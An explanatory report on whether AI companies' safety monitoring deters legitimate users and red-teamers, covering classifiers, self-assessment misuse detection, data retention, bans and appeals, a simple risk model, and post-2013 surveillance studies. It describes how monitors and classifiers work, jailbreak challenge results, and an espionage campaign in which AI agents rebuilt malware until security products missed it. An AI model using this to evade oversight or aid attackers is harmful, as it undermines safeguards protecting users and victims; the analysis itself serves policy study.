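# Chilling effects of AI safety monitoring on legitimate users and independent red-teamers

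## What AI companies monitor and what a chilling effect is

Companies that offer AI chatbots to the public monitor conversations to keep people from using AI for fraud, hacking, violence or weapons. Automated systems screen what users type and what the model answers, employees look at some of the flagged conversations, and users who appear to break the rules can lose their accounts. These checks also catch people with no plans to misuse AI. Some of them are red-teamers, who test a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm so that someone can fix the flaw, and their requests can look the same as an attacker's.

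A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful, useful activity because they fear surveillance, misjudgement or punishment. The term comes from American free-speech law, where courts worried that broad or vague rules would deter legal speech. With AI, the worry is that people who know about the monitoring will stop probing models or will not report harmful outputs they find. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both faced disputes over this in 2026 and publish accounts of how their monitoring works.

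### From a request to a closed account

Suppose a security researcher asks Claude to look for a weakness in a program and then write code that exploits it. The first obstacle is that Claude may refuse, because developers train their models to refuse some kinds of requests. The refusal may be the only consequence.

Classifiers run a second check at the same time. These smaller automated systems read requests or outputs and flag those that look harmful. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes running several at once, each looking for one type of harm. After a flag, Anthropic can add instructions to the model's system prompt, the standing text that the model receives along with the user's words, to steer the answer away from usable malware, for example. Its description of this method doesn't mention notifying the user. Anthropic can also stop the answer altogether. With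 Claude Fable 5, a highly capable model that Anthropic released in June 2026, a less capable model answers the flagged request instead and the user gets a notice, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably benign, because this "safety margin" lets fewer harmful ones through. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A harmless request or account that the system flags as harmful is a false positive. At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, a figure that includes both correct flags and false positives.

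The researcher may get an answer and still come under review later. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), classifiers that review conversations afterwards can outperform real-time ones, which must be quick and cheap to run. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method in which Claude assesses its own conversations. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction, and the model outputs an assessment of whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether the model refused, and how urgently a human should look. On Fable 5, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

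Even with a false positive rate of 1%, most flags can be wrong, because harmless conversations far outnumber harmful ones. If 100 conversations in every 100,000 were harmful (an invented figure), the method would flag 78 of those and about 1,000 harmless ones. The method therefore relies heavily on the people who review the flags and on the priority score they use to decide which to review first.

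At OpenAI, trained staff read a flagged conversation in context, along with the user's behaviour over time, and then dismiss it, escalate it or find a violation. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company may then disable the account, ban the person's other accounts and try to block new ones, and it notifies the police when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. These are all forms of account-level enforcement, meaning action against the user rather than the single request, which also includes milder steps such as warnings and temporary suspensions.

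OpenAI's grounds for warning a user include "attempts to bypass safety filters", which is a fair description of red-teaming, and the list makes no exception for research. The same help page says that discussing a sensitive topic will not, by itself, get an account permanently closed. Anthropic warns users when it believes their prompts violate its usage policy. For customers who connect their own software to Claude, Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says the warnings are based on thresholds for the whole account, so one employee's tests can count against everyone who shares it.

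Both companies accept appeals. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts, received 35,000 appeals and overturned 1,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. About 3% of appeals succeeded, and about one in every 690 bans was reversed. Neither figure is an error rate, because Anthropic also bans accounts for reasons such as an unsupported location, many people who run fake accounts have no reason to appeal, and some honest users will not have bothered to.

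### What the companies keep, and who can read it

How long a company keeps the researcher's conversations depends on the product, the model and whether a classifier has flagged them. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *Covered Models* and OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* list the main retention periods. "Covered models" are models Anthropic considers capable enough to need extra safeguards, including Fable 5 and its successors up to Fable 5.2.

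| Company | Data | How long the company keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Consumer chats that the user deletes | Up to 30 days after deletion |
| Anthropic | Consumer chats that the user lets the company train on | Up to 5 years, in de-identified form |
| Anthropic | Chats that automated systems flag as violations | Up to 2 years; the classification scores up to 7 years |
| Anthropic | Feedback, such as a thumbs-down or a bug report | 5 years |
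| Anthropic | Prompts and outputs of covered models | At least 30 days by default |
| OpenAI | Saved ChatGPT chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; longer if de-identified or needed for security or legal reasons |

The two-year and seven-year periods for flagged chats also apply to Anthropic's commercial customers. Some of those customers had agreements under which Anthropic stored nothing, but that is no longer the default for the covered models. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, this is because some attacks show up only across many requests. A user might send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets through, and each looks unremarkable on its own.

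Eligible businesses can still get a temporary exemption from storage, though Anthropic's real-time classifiers and enforcement continue to apply to them. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that a longer-term arrangement, which lets customers hold the monitoring data in their own cloud, entered public beta in November 2026. This may ease a company's worry about who reads its data, but it does little for a tester who worries about being banned.

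By default, no one at Anthropic can read conversations retained under the covered-models policy. A small set of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Anthropic wrote these rules for organisations whose conversations it previously did not retain, not for consumer accounts. OpenAI describes its own reviewers' access as limited, secure and confidential. OpenAI (2025) also provides user data to governments in response to valid legal process, or where it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

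Users learn only part of this as it happens. A Fable 5 user sees the fallback notice. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, the company "may" notify a user of the details and reasons after an enforcement action. Anthropic's retention page for consumers includes no promise to notify users when the company's systems flag a chat or a reviewer opens one. A tester who has heard nothing therefore cannot tell whether an earlier experiment went unnoticed or produced a score that will stay on file for seven years.

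### What monitoring prevents

AI companies have strong reasons to monitor conversations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage operation, which the company links to Russia, that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The operators used Claude to build phishing sites, run commands on victims' machines and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Anthropic disrupted the activity and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Many steps in such a campaign, such as registering a web domain or exporting a mailbox, are ordinary office work when seen one at a time.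 This is a serious argument for keeping conversations and reading them together.

Another case in the same account shows why a company cannot just take a tester's word that their work is legitimate. An attacker who stole data from software companies and extorted them also claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the victims. Companies pay these bounties for reports of security flaws. If the claim is true, the attacker had a record of legitimate security research and also committed crimes against the same firms.

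### Probing, analysing, reporting and publishing

A wrongful ban harms the person who loses the account. It has a chilling effect when that person or others who hear about it become more careful than they need to be. The 2026 complaints that OpenAI had closed innocent users' accounts for "cyber abuse" matter here mostly because of this effect. Fear of a ban is enough to cause a chilling effect, even if no one has been banned.

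Of the activities people may give up, probing a model is the riskiest. Testers often look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and even trying to get past them breaks OpenAI's rules.

Asking a chatbot to analyse a harmful output can get a user flagged, which many users would not expect. Someone who receives dangerous advice from a chatbot may paste it into a new conversation and ask what is wrong with it. Anthropic's classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons scan inputs as well as outputs, so the pasted text can trigger a flag even though the user didn't write it.

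Anyone who reports the output to the company hands over the evidence, often with proof that they got around a safeguard. The companies ask for such reports, and Anthropic opened a new channel for Fable 5 jailbreaks in mid-2026. OpenAI also warns that misuse of its complaints process, such as sending "manifestly unfounded notices", may lead to action. An honest mistake should not count as misuse, though the reporter has to trust OpenAI to agree.

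A tester can publish a finding without passing it through a classifier. But a public post can still be traced to an account, and Anthropic monitors social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums where bad actors might operate. Publishing also spreads the finding most widely, to other researchers and to attackers.

### What a fall in activity can mean

Usage data alone cannot show a chilling effect. Suppose a company answers 1,000 requests a week for help finding software vulnerabilities, then tightens its monitoring and answers only 600. People may be asking as often as before, with the classifier blocking 400 of the requests. The company can check this in its records of blocked requests. The number of blocks can also change when users' behavior doesn't. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that fallbacks on biology questions dropped by about 85% in the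 company's tests when it retrained its biology classifier in August 2026. After that, Fable 5 would have answered more biology questions even if users had asked no more than before.

The missing requests may instead belong to honest people who have stopped asking, which is the chilling effect proper, or to people who now ask elsewhere, which is displacement. Displacement happens with malicious users too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister. The model refused, but status reports that the user later asked ChatGPT to edit suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. When an honest tester moves to another company's model, the research continues, but the first company no longer hears about the flaws in its product.

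Or the missing requests may have come from criminals who gave up, in which case the monitoring worked. Only blocked requests appear directly in the company's records. In the other cases, the company just receives no requests. Several of these possibilities can apply to one person, who might run into two blocks, move to a rival model and then drop the project.

Even the companies' own threat reports can be interpreted in more than one way. Apart from one case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), none of the misuse that Anthropic described in September 2026 involved Fable 5 or the related but less restricted Mythos 5. The safeguards may have worked, or attackers may have preferred models with fewer safeguards. Misuse also had little time to appear, because the cases ran from December 2025 to August 2026, while Fable 5 came out on 9 June and soon went offline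 for almost three weeks.

### A simple model of the decision

Whether a person holds back depends on what there is to gain and to lose. Let B be the benefit that the person expects from a test or a report, in money, reputation or satisfaction, after subtracting the cost of the time. Let q be the chance, as the person sees it, of losing the account because of it, and let L be the size of that loss. Someone who weighs only the averages goes ahead if

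B > q × L

and holds back once q rises above B ÷ L. Take B = $500 and L = $20,000. The threshold is 500 ÷ 20,000, or 2.5%. At a perceived risk of 2% the expected loss is $400 and the test goes ahead. At 3% it is $600, and the test does not happen. A cautious person who could not easily absorb the loss would stop sooner.

A loss of $20,000 is plausible for a freelance programmer who uses the account for paid work, especially if the company also bans their other accounts. That figure would be far too high for a casual user. The right to export data after a ban, which Anthropic offers with some restrictions, lowers L slightly.

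A benefit of $500 can be realistic even where large rewards are on offer. In 2025 Anthropic paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole field of harmful questions. In an earlier public challenge with eight questions, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four of them went on to answer all eight, and those four needed about 50 hours each on average. At those odds, a $26,000 prize has an expected value of about $300, before accounting for the time spent, although a guaranteed $26,000 would outweigh any risk to a $20,000 account. Someone who only reports a bad answer usually earns nothing.

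Small risks also add up. If each testing session carries a perceived risk of 0.1%, a project of 50 sessions carries a perceived risk of 1 − 0.999^50, or about 4.9%. A tester who expects $500 from the whole project would drop it, although no single session looks dangerous. Because q is a belief, it can change even when enforcement doesn't. Outsiders have no figures on how often companies ban good-faith testers, so one widely shared story of a closed account may raise q a lot.

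The tester bears all of q × L, while the model's other users, possible victims of misuse and the company itself get most of the benefit of a fixed flaw. Suppose a test is worth $500 to the tester and another $10,000 to everyone else. Counting both benefits, the test is worth running up to a perceived risk of 52.5%, but a sensible tester will decline to run it above 2.5%.

Bug bounties narrow the gap by raising B. Vetted access, which means looser safeguards for users whose identity and purpose the company has checked, lowers q. A safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish good-faith research, would also lower q, but it would reduce the risk for anyone who can pass as a researcher, which might well have included the extortionist with the bug bounties.

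## Wikipedia reading and Google searches after the 2013 surveillance disclosures

On 6 June 2013 the Guardian began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA). They described PRISM, a programme through which the agency obtained data from nine technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook. The programme had included Google since January 2009, but many more people knew about it after the disclosures.

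The 2013 surveillance disclosures were a natural experiment, an event that researchers did not arrange but can use to compare behaviour before and after. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, studied visits to Wikipedia articles, and Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches. All three were testing whether people stop looking things up when they learn that a government may be watching.

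### Penney's 48 Wikipedia articles

*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examined traffic to 48 English Wikipedia articles that people might feel nervous about opening. Each article matched a keyword under the heading "terrorism" in a list that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. The keywords range from "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack" to "Pakistan", "nationalism" and "pirates". Penney assumed only that the list covered the kind of subject readers might avoid, not that they knew about the list. The articles drew about 81 million views over the 32-month study, from January 2012 to August 2014.

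To check that these subjects worry people, Penney asked 415 internet users to rate them from 1 to 5. On average, respondents gave a low rating of 1.95 to the likelihood of getting into trouble with the government for reading about them. They gave 2.62 to the likelihood that they would avoid the subject if they knew the government was monitoring people online. This avoidance rating varied a lot by subject, with 3.46 for improvised explosive devices and 2.07 for Nigeria.

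Average monthly views of the 48 articles fell 19%, from 2.78 million before June 2013 to 2.25 million afterwards. That comparison doesn't account for existing trends, so Penney also used an interrupted time series. He fitted one straight line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after, then measured the drop between the lines and the change in slope.

The article on Hamas distorted the result. It usually had about 72,000 views a month, but 929,000 in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014, both months when Israel and Hamas were fighting in Gaza. The 2014 spike came near the end of the study and raised the trend line for the months after June 2013. With the article included, views dropped by about a third in June 2013 and then rose slowly. Without it, they dropped by just under a quarter and kept falling.

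Penney then narrowed the set to the 30 articles that raters found most sensitive, leaving out the one on ammonium nitrate because of a single extreme month. For comparison, Penney ran the same analysis on articles about domestic security agencies, articles about infrastructure such as bridges and airports, the most popular articles of the period, and the whole English Wikipedia. The table gives the results, with some percentages and the later trends calculated from Penney's figures.

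| Articles | Drop in June 2013 | Monthly trend before | Monthly trend after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 on terrorism | 34% | +47,000 views | +12,000 |
| 47 on terrorism, without Hamas | 24% | +41,000 | −26,000 |
| 30 most sensitive | 26% | +26,000 | −12,000 |
| 23 on domestic security, without outliers | 19% | +3,000 | −4,000 |
| 34 on infrastructure | 2% | −11,000 | −9,000 |
| 26 most popular | 7% | −48,000 | +129,000 |
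| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | +114 million | +67 million |

The change of trend is statistically significant only for the 47 articles and the 30 most sensitive ones, which fits a chilling effect. The immediate drop is harder to interpret because Wikipedia as a whole lost 15% of its views in the same month. Subtracting this from the drop for the 47 articles leaves about 10 percentage points, a figure that Penney also gives. Before the final paper came out, Joseph Menn (2016) reported a much larger figure for Reuters, writing that traffic had "plunged nearly 30 percent". Penney also claimed "compelling evidence" of chilling effects in the draft abstract, but only "evidence" in the published one.

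The articles on domestic security are the closest match to the terrorism articles, and views of them fell by 19%. Penney calls this drop statistically insignificant, but the results table in the same paper gives a p-value of 0.010, meaning that a change this large would turn up only about 1% of the time if there had been no real change. When Penney corrected for the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other, the drop for the security articles shrank to 7% and was no longer significant, while views of the sensitive terrorism articles still fell by 25%. The gap between the two groups is 7 percentage points without the correction and 18 with it.

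### The reanalysis in Wikimedia's lawsuit

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA in 2015 and offered the study as evidence in the *Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2018). Alan Salzberg, a statistician whom the US Department of Justice hired to review the study, rejected almost all of it in the *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019).

Salzberg's main objection concerns timing. Of the 48 articles, 35 peaked in views before May 2013, and only two peaked in May. Total views, excluding the Hamas article, peaked in April 2013, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing. Penney's model assumes that any break in the trend came in June, but when Salzberg moved the break one month earlier, the results appeared to confirm that one too. On this account, people read about terrorism because of the bombing and then lost interest, so views would have fallen even without Snowden's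 disclosures.

The count of peaks is weaker evidence than it looks, since an article can have its busiest month during a news event in 2012 and still lose readers suddenly in June 2013. Moving the break is a stronger objection, because it is hard to date a turning point to a particular month when monthly totals vary this much, and here a difference of one month separates two explanations.

Penney (2019), in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, answered that combining articles is standard practice because it removes noise. He also argued that Salzberg had picked misleading examples. Salzberg had chosen the four articles with the most views (Pakistan, Iran, Nigeria and Afghanistan), but raters had given them some of the lowest sensitivity scores. Penney instead showed the four most sensitive articles (improvised explosive device, dirty bomb, car bomb and ammonium nitrate). Views of each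 rose until June 2013 and then fell. The ammonium nitrate article had an unusually high 138,363 views in April 2013, but the pattern held when Penney replaced that number with the average of March and May, about 49,000. Penney also compared models with a break in March, April, May or June using cross-validation, which tests a model on data left out when fitting it, and presented the results as disproof of an earlier turning point.

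The reply addresses the objection that unrelated articles caused the fall. It does much less to separate fear from fading news interest, because people would hesitate to open articles about bombs under surveillance but would also look them up after a bombing. A better test would use subjects that the bombing put in the news but that nobody would be nervous about reading, such as the marathon itself.

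None of Penney's comparison groups is a good guide to how views of the terrorism articles would have changed without the disclosures. Salzberg pointed out that the trends already differed before June 2013. Views of the terrorism articles were rising, views of the infrastructure articles were falling, and views of the security and popular articles had no significant trend. Salzberg also found two articles with identical counts in 30 of the 32 months, which looked like a copying error but made little difference to the results.

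The two sides also disagreed about whether the effect lasted. Penney's data stop in August 2014, and the paper leaves open what happened later. Salzberg added figures for July 2015 to November 2018 and found many months with 60,000 to 70,000 views per article, about the level of the busiest months before the disclosures. The two sets of figures probably count different things, so this may not be a full recovery. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a largely favourable review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, noted that Penney's data cover only desktop views, while readers were moving to phones. Salzberg's later figures cover all platforms. Leaving out phone views would exaggerate how long Penney's decline lasted, and including them only in the later figures would exaggerate the recovery.

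Penney's comparison articles partly address this problem, because they would have lost desktop readers too, and they showed no significant change of trend in June 2013. Even so, the figures can neither establish nor rule out a lasting effect. They also count page views rather than people and do not record readers' countries. Penney acknowledges that readers may have found the same information elsewhere (displacement).

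In a *Second Salzberg Declaration* (2019), Salzberg repeated that nothing in the data ties a fall in reading to Upstream, the NSA programme at issue in the lawsuit. That mattered to the court, but it is less relevant to whether people read less when they feel watched, since most readers probably did not distinguish one NSA programme from another.

### Marthews and Tucker's 282 search terms

Marthews and Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), used weekly figures for 2013 from Google Trends, a public tool that shows how popular a search term is. Of their 282 terms, 50 came from Google's list of the top searches of 2013, and 101 came from a group of young professionals whom they asked for embarrassing searches unrelated to national security. The rest came from the same Homeland Security list that Penney later used. They covered the United States and its ten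 largest trading partners, which include Canada, China, Germany and Saudi Arabia.

Nearly 6,000 online workers then rated one term each, from 1 to 5, on questions such as how likely it was to get them into trouble with the US government or with a friend. The Homeland Security terms averaged 1.62 for trouble with the government, barely more than the embarrassing terms at 1.59, because the list includes harmless words such as "agriculture". Marthews and Tucker therefore sorted terms by their ratings instead of by their original list. They compared terms rated above average with those rated below, before and after 6 June, while allowing for each term's usual popularity, differences between countries and week-to-week swings.

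After the disclosures, searches for terms likely to cause trouble with the government fell by 2.1 points across the eleven countries, on an index that runs from 0 to 100 and averaged about 13. They fell by 3.3 points in the United States and by 1.9 in the other ten countries. Searches for terms likely to cause trouble with a friend did not fall in the United States and fell by 0.5 points elsewhere. There were good reasons to expect no change, and Tucker listed some in a note that Wittes (2014) published as *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, including the possibility that few people cared about the disclosures.

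These points are hard to convert into a percentage. Marthews and Tucker give a fall of "roughly" 10% for the government-sensitive terms, while Penney, citing a working paper of theirs also dated 2015, gives 5%. Dividing 2.1 by the overall average gives about 16%, but that average covers all the terms, not just the sensitive ones.

The results outside the United States also differ between versions. The first version, Marthews and Tucker (2014), had the same number of search terms and countries as the later one. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on a statistics blog, described the first version's result as a small but definite change in the United States and none in other countries. It called the claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration". The change in other countries appears only in the later version, so it deserves less trust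 than the American one, which appears in both.

### How well the Google result holds up

To check their result, Marthews and Tucker repeated the analysis for 2012 as if the disclosures had happened in early June of that year. They found no effect, so an ordinary summer dip does not explain the result. They also controlled for the number of news stories about the NSA and Snowden, and their estimates did not change.

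The news check is weaker than it sounds because it counts stories about surveillance, so it cannot detect falling interest in terrorism after the Boston Marathon bombing. It also could not have changed the results for the United States, because the model already adjusted for each week separately, which removed the news count from the calculation.

A more useful check compares only the five weeks before the disclosures with the five weeks after. This window starts in early May, more than two weeks after the bombing, so it excludes the peak of public interest. In the United States, each extra point on the government-trouble scale was associated with a fall of 2.0 index points in this window, compared with 2.2 over the whole year. Interest in the bombing may still have been fading in May, but to explain the result, that decline would have to account for nearly all of the effect without the largest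 spike. This comparison is better evidence on timing than Penney's monthly totals. In the other countries, the short-term fall was smaller and only marginally significant.

The short window also helps with a problem in the comparison terms. Google's list of top searches covers 2013, so a term could be on it because of something that happened that autumn. Searches for that term would then rise after June, which would exaggerate any relative drop in searches for the sensitive terms. The 2012 check would miss this because the events of autumn 2013 had not happened yet.

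The Google data are also noisier than Wikipedia's counts. Google reports a term's rescaled share of all searches, not the number of searches. If total searches grow by 10% and searches for "dirty bomb" stay the same, that term's share falls by about 9%. Comparing sensitive terms with others partly corrects for this, since growth in total searches lowers every term's share. IZA World of Labor, which publishes research summaries for policymakers, warns that Google does not describe its method well enough or label different versions of the data, and that Google cannot always place searches in the right country. Google also had a minor share of the search market in South Korea and was not among the top two search engines in China, so the figures for those countries may describe unusual users.

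Some people may have searched somewhere other than Google. Marthews and Tucker found the alternatives too small to matter much. At the end of 2013, DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises privacy, had 0.4% of Google's traffic. Daily users of Tor, which hides a person's identity online, rose from under one million to over five million and then settled at two to three million. Those numbers rule out a large move away from Google in general, but not a move by the people who make sensitive searches, who may be a very small share of Google's users.

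The study ends in December 2013, so it cannot show whether the fall lasted longer than about seven months. Penney mentions research on Microsoft's Bing in which people changed their behaviour right after the disclosures, but the changes "faded quickly". There is fairly good evidence that sensitive searches in the United States fell modestly during the first weeks, but poor evidence of a permanent change.

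### From reading under surveillance to testing an AI model

If the disclosures caused these falls, they did so by changing what people believed. A widely shared story about a closed account might affect AI testers in the same way. The worry may also spread beyond the company in the story. Wikipedia was not one of the nine companies in the PRISM documents, so if its readers held back, they were reacting to something more general than a warning about that site. Similarly, a report about OpenAI could make Claude users more careful, although neither study tested anything like this.

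An AI company cannot prosecute anyone, which should make its monitoring less frightening than a government's, although OpenAI does pass some conversations on to the police. An AI company can also take away a tool that someone uses for work, whereas the NSA had no comparable penalty for Wikipedia readers, who need no account to read an article.

Opening an encyclopedia article is legal and doesn't break the website's rules, so a reader who worries about it is afraid of being misunderstood. A red-teamer who tries to get past a safeguard is breaking OpenAI's rules, so the company could act against the tester even if it fully understood what the tester was doing.

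Penney saw no evidence that anyone had been punished for reading Wikipedia, doubts that fear of prosecution fully explains the fall, and prefers a broader explanation, in which mass surveillance makes people conform and censor themselves. But even a tiny perceived risk can deter someone who has little to gain. In the model from the previous section, someone who would pay 50 cents to satisfy their curiosity about dirty bombs, and imagines a loss of $20,000, stops once the perceived risk passes 0.50 ÷ 20,000, or one in 40,000. A tester with $500 to gain and the same amount to lose would accept a risk 1,000 times as high. Testers face a more concrete threat than readers did, but many also have a stronger reason to continue, so the 5% or 10% fall seen in 2013 cannot be used to estimate the effect on red-teaming.

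Testers in 2026 also have better alternatives than Google users had in 2013. They can switch to a rival company's model, or download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where no company reads the conversation. The same amount of fear may therefore lead more people to switch models and fewer to stop testing, at least among those who care about AI models in general rather than one company's product.

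Both studies measure averages over large numbers of people. A 10% fall in reading could mean that everyone reads a little less or that a few people stop completely, and the difference may not matter much for an encyclopedia. Finding serious flaws depends on far fewer people. If two of the four people who completed Anthropic's public jailbreak challenge gave up testing, the company's total usage would look the same.

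## Experiments and surveys that tell people they are being watched

Page views and search figures do not show what individual people believed about surveillance in 2013 or why some of them held back. Researchers can study these questions more directly by reminding randomly chosen people that someone may be watching them and comparing them with people who get no reminder, or by asking people how they would react to a described situation. Both methods mostly measure what people say, and most of the studies are about political opinions or personal information, which are very different from testing an AI model.

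### Reminders about the NSA and about cookies

Elizabeth Stoycheff, a communication researcher at Wayne State University, ran an early experiment of this kind in January 2015 and published it in 2016. A survey company recruited 255 American adults with roughly the same mix of sex, age and education as the country. During the questionnaire, 121 of them saw a notice three times saying that the researchers would try to keep their answers confidential but could do nothing about the NSA's monitoring of citizens online. Everyone then saw an invented Facebook post about American airstrikes against the Islamic State and rated from 0 to 10 how likely they would be to like it, share it, comment on it or write their own post on the subject.

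The reminder had no detectable effect on willingness to speak, either on average or when Stoycheff took into account whether people thought most Americans disagreed with them. She found an effect only when she also considered whether people thought the surveillance was justified. Those who had seen the reminder and accepted surveillance as necessary were less willing to express an opinion they believed to be unpopular.

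This is weaker evidence than a general drop in willingness. Answers varied so much that, with groups of this size, the experiment could reliably detect only an average drop of about one point or more on the ten-point scale, so it could easily have missed a small chilling effect. A pattern that depends on three conditions at once can also appear by chance in a sample of 255. Stoycheff randomly assigned only the reminder, so people who approve of surveillance may differ from the others in ways that explain the result.

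In a later experiment, published in 2023, Stoycheff tested a more familiar kind of notice on 540 Americans. They saw a website privacy policy that mentioned either cookies, which track visitors, or content moderation. Both notices caused negative feelings, but only the cookie notice had a chilling effect. Stoycheff wrote in The Conversation's *Browser cookies make people more cautious online, study finds* that people who saw the cookie notice said they were less inclined to give their opinions, look things up or challenge prevailing views.

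AI companies use classifiers to block answers, which resembles content moderation, and store conversations for later review, which resembles tracking. If Stoycheff's result carried over, storing conversations would make users hold back more than blocking answers would. The result may not carry over to testers, who can lose an account because of what they ask, a risk that someone reading a cookie notice does not face.

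### Government, company or a personal notice

In *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, Penney (2017) compared how people said they would react to different hypothetical threats. He surveyed 1,212 American internet users in March 2014, recruiting them through a crowdsourcing service. The threats included a vague new law against online harassment, online monitoring by the government or an internet company, a legal notice about something the respondent had posted, and a friend's post about receiving such a notice.

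The table combines strong and moderate answers, such as "much less likely" and "somewhat less likely". A dash means that Penney gives no figure.

| Situation | Less likely to speak or write on certain topics | More careful about what they say | More careful about what they search for | Less likely to share things they made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal legal notice | 75% | 81% | 59% | 72% |
| Government surveillance | 62% | 78% | 78% | 60% |
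| Friend's legal notice | – | 76% | 77% | – |
| Vague law on harassment | 39% | 69% | – | 34% |
| Company surveillance | – | 61% | 65% | – |

Routine monitoring by an AI company is most like company surveillance, the last row, which made the smallest share of people careful about what they said. A warning email is closer to the personal notice, and a widely shared post about a closed account is closer to the friend's notice. The share of people made careful about what they said was 15 percentage points higher for a friend's notice than for company surveillance. The comparison is rough, because the notices threatened legal action and an account ban does not. OpenAI's users may fall somewhere between company and government surveillance, since the company refers some conversations to the police.

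Penney also asked what people would do about a legal notice they believed was mistaken. 34% said they would challenge it, 36% said they would not, and 30% did not know. Among those who would not or were unsure, 81% gave the cost as a reason, 66% the time, and 53% a wish to avoid trouble. Appealing to an AI company doesn't require a lawyer, so cost should matter less, but the other two reasons still apply.

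Every respondent judged imagined situations, and no comparison group answered the same questions without a threat, so these percentages don't estimate how many people would actually stop. Being "more careful" can also mean rewording a sentence. Government surveillance, however, was already known to be real, because Snowden's disclosures were nine months old. Yet 52% of the respondents said they shared or posted things online at least several times a week. Some may already have been avoiding certain topics, but surveillance had clearly not driven them off the internet.

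### Nineteen prompts in six weeks

*The Chilling Effects of Digital Dataveillance* (Büchi, Festic and Latzer, 2022) proposes a model of how data collection leads to self-censorship and an agenda for testing it. "Dataveillance" means collecting and analysing people's digital traces automatically and continuously, without targeting anyone in particular. In the model, people first notice the practice through their own experience or the news. They then feel more watched, expect some vague harm and hold back from legitimate activity. The process can stop at any step, for example if people notice the data collection but don't care.

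The three researchers and a colleague later tested the model in a larger experiment than Stoycheff's, reported in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026). They sent 19 prompts over six weeks in 2023 to internet users in German-speaking Switzerland, and analysed the answers of the 827 people who completed at least 12. Each prompt contained a short notification and a news article on a sensitive subject. Each time, participants had a 70% chance of getting a version about data collection, and otherwise got one without it. For example, one article without it covered a new abortion ban in some American states, and the matching version described women deleting period-tracking apps because they feared their data could be used in connection with the ban.

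After reading about data collection, people were 0.17 points less comfortable, on a scale from 1 to 5, with sharing their opinion on the subject online. The odds that they would search for information on it and paste in a link fell by 13%, and the odds that they would answer a personal question about it fell by 23%. If 80% of people would normally do each of these (an invented figure), about 78% would still search and 75% would still answer. Searching and answering are small but real actions, so these two results are more convincing than answers to a hypothetical question.

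The articles raised people's feeling of being watched by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, while their comfort with sharing opinions fell four times as much. In the model, the first change causes the second, but something else may have contributed. An article about period-tracking apps gives readers a specific reason to be careful about one subject, which a general question about feeling watched might not pick up. The stories in the two versions also differed, and people may have found one more awkward to discuss. The researchers dropped two of the 19 subjects because the articles on them had not made people feel more watched.

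Participants who happened to receive more of these articles over the six weeks were less comfortable searching, but not significantly less comfortable sharing opinions or answering personal questions. Festic and colleagues conclude that the effect is mainly a reaction in the moment. Their test for a lasting effect was weak, though, because most participants would have received between 11 and 15 articles, so their exposure differed little.

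The average effect was small, but individual effects ranged from a drop of about half a point in comfort with sharing opinions to a slight increase.

When the team tested its materials on 2,974 other people, the news articles made them feel more watched, but the notification about data use had no significant effect of its own. Penney's result for the friend's notice is consistent with this. A news story about a banned researcher may therefore deter more people than the monitoring terms in a company's privacy policy.

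### What people say and what they do

Other experiments and surveys have had mixed results. Festic and colleagues summarise many of them. Stubenvoll and Binder taught 500 mostly female Austrian students about data collection or privacy protection and found no significant effect on their behaviour. Maaß and colleagues examined more than seven million comments on German Facebook pages before and after a law against hate speech. The share of deleted comments rose slightly, but the number and tone of comments showed no other sign of self-censorship. *Chilling Effects as a Result of Corporate Surveillance* (Strycharz and Segijn, 2024) reports that, in studies of advertising in the United States and the Netherlands, the effect depended on how companies collected the data and was more common among Americans. Daoust Braun (2026) describes the effects in this field as generally small.

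Surveys that ask people directly give much larger numbers. In Latzer and colleagues' 2020 survey of 1,202 Swiss internet users, between 20% and 45% said they held back, depending on the activity. In the later Swiss experiment, behavior changed by a few percentage points at most, although the experiment measured only the effect of one more reminder on people who already lived with data collection.

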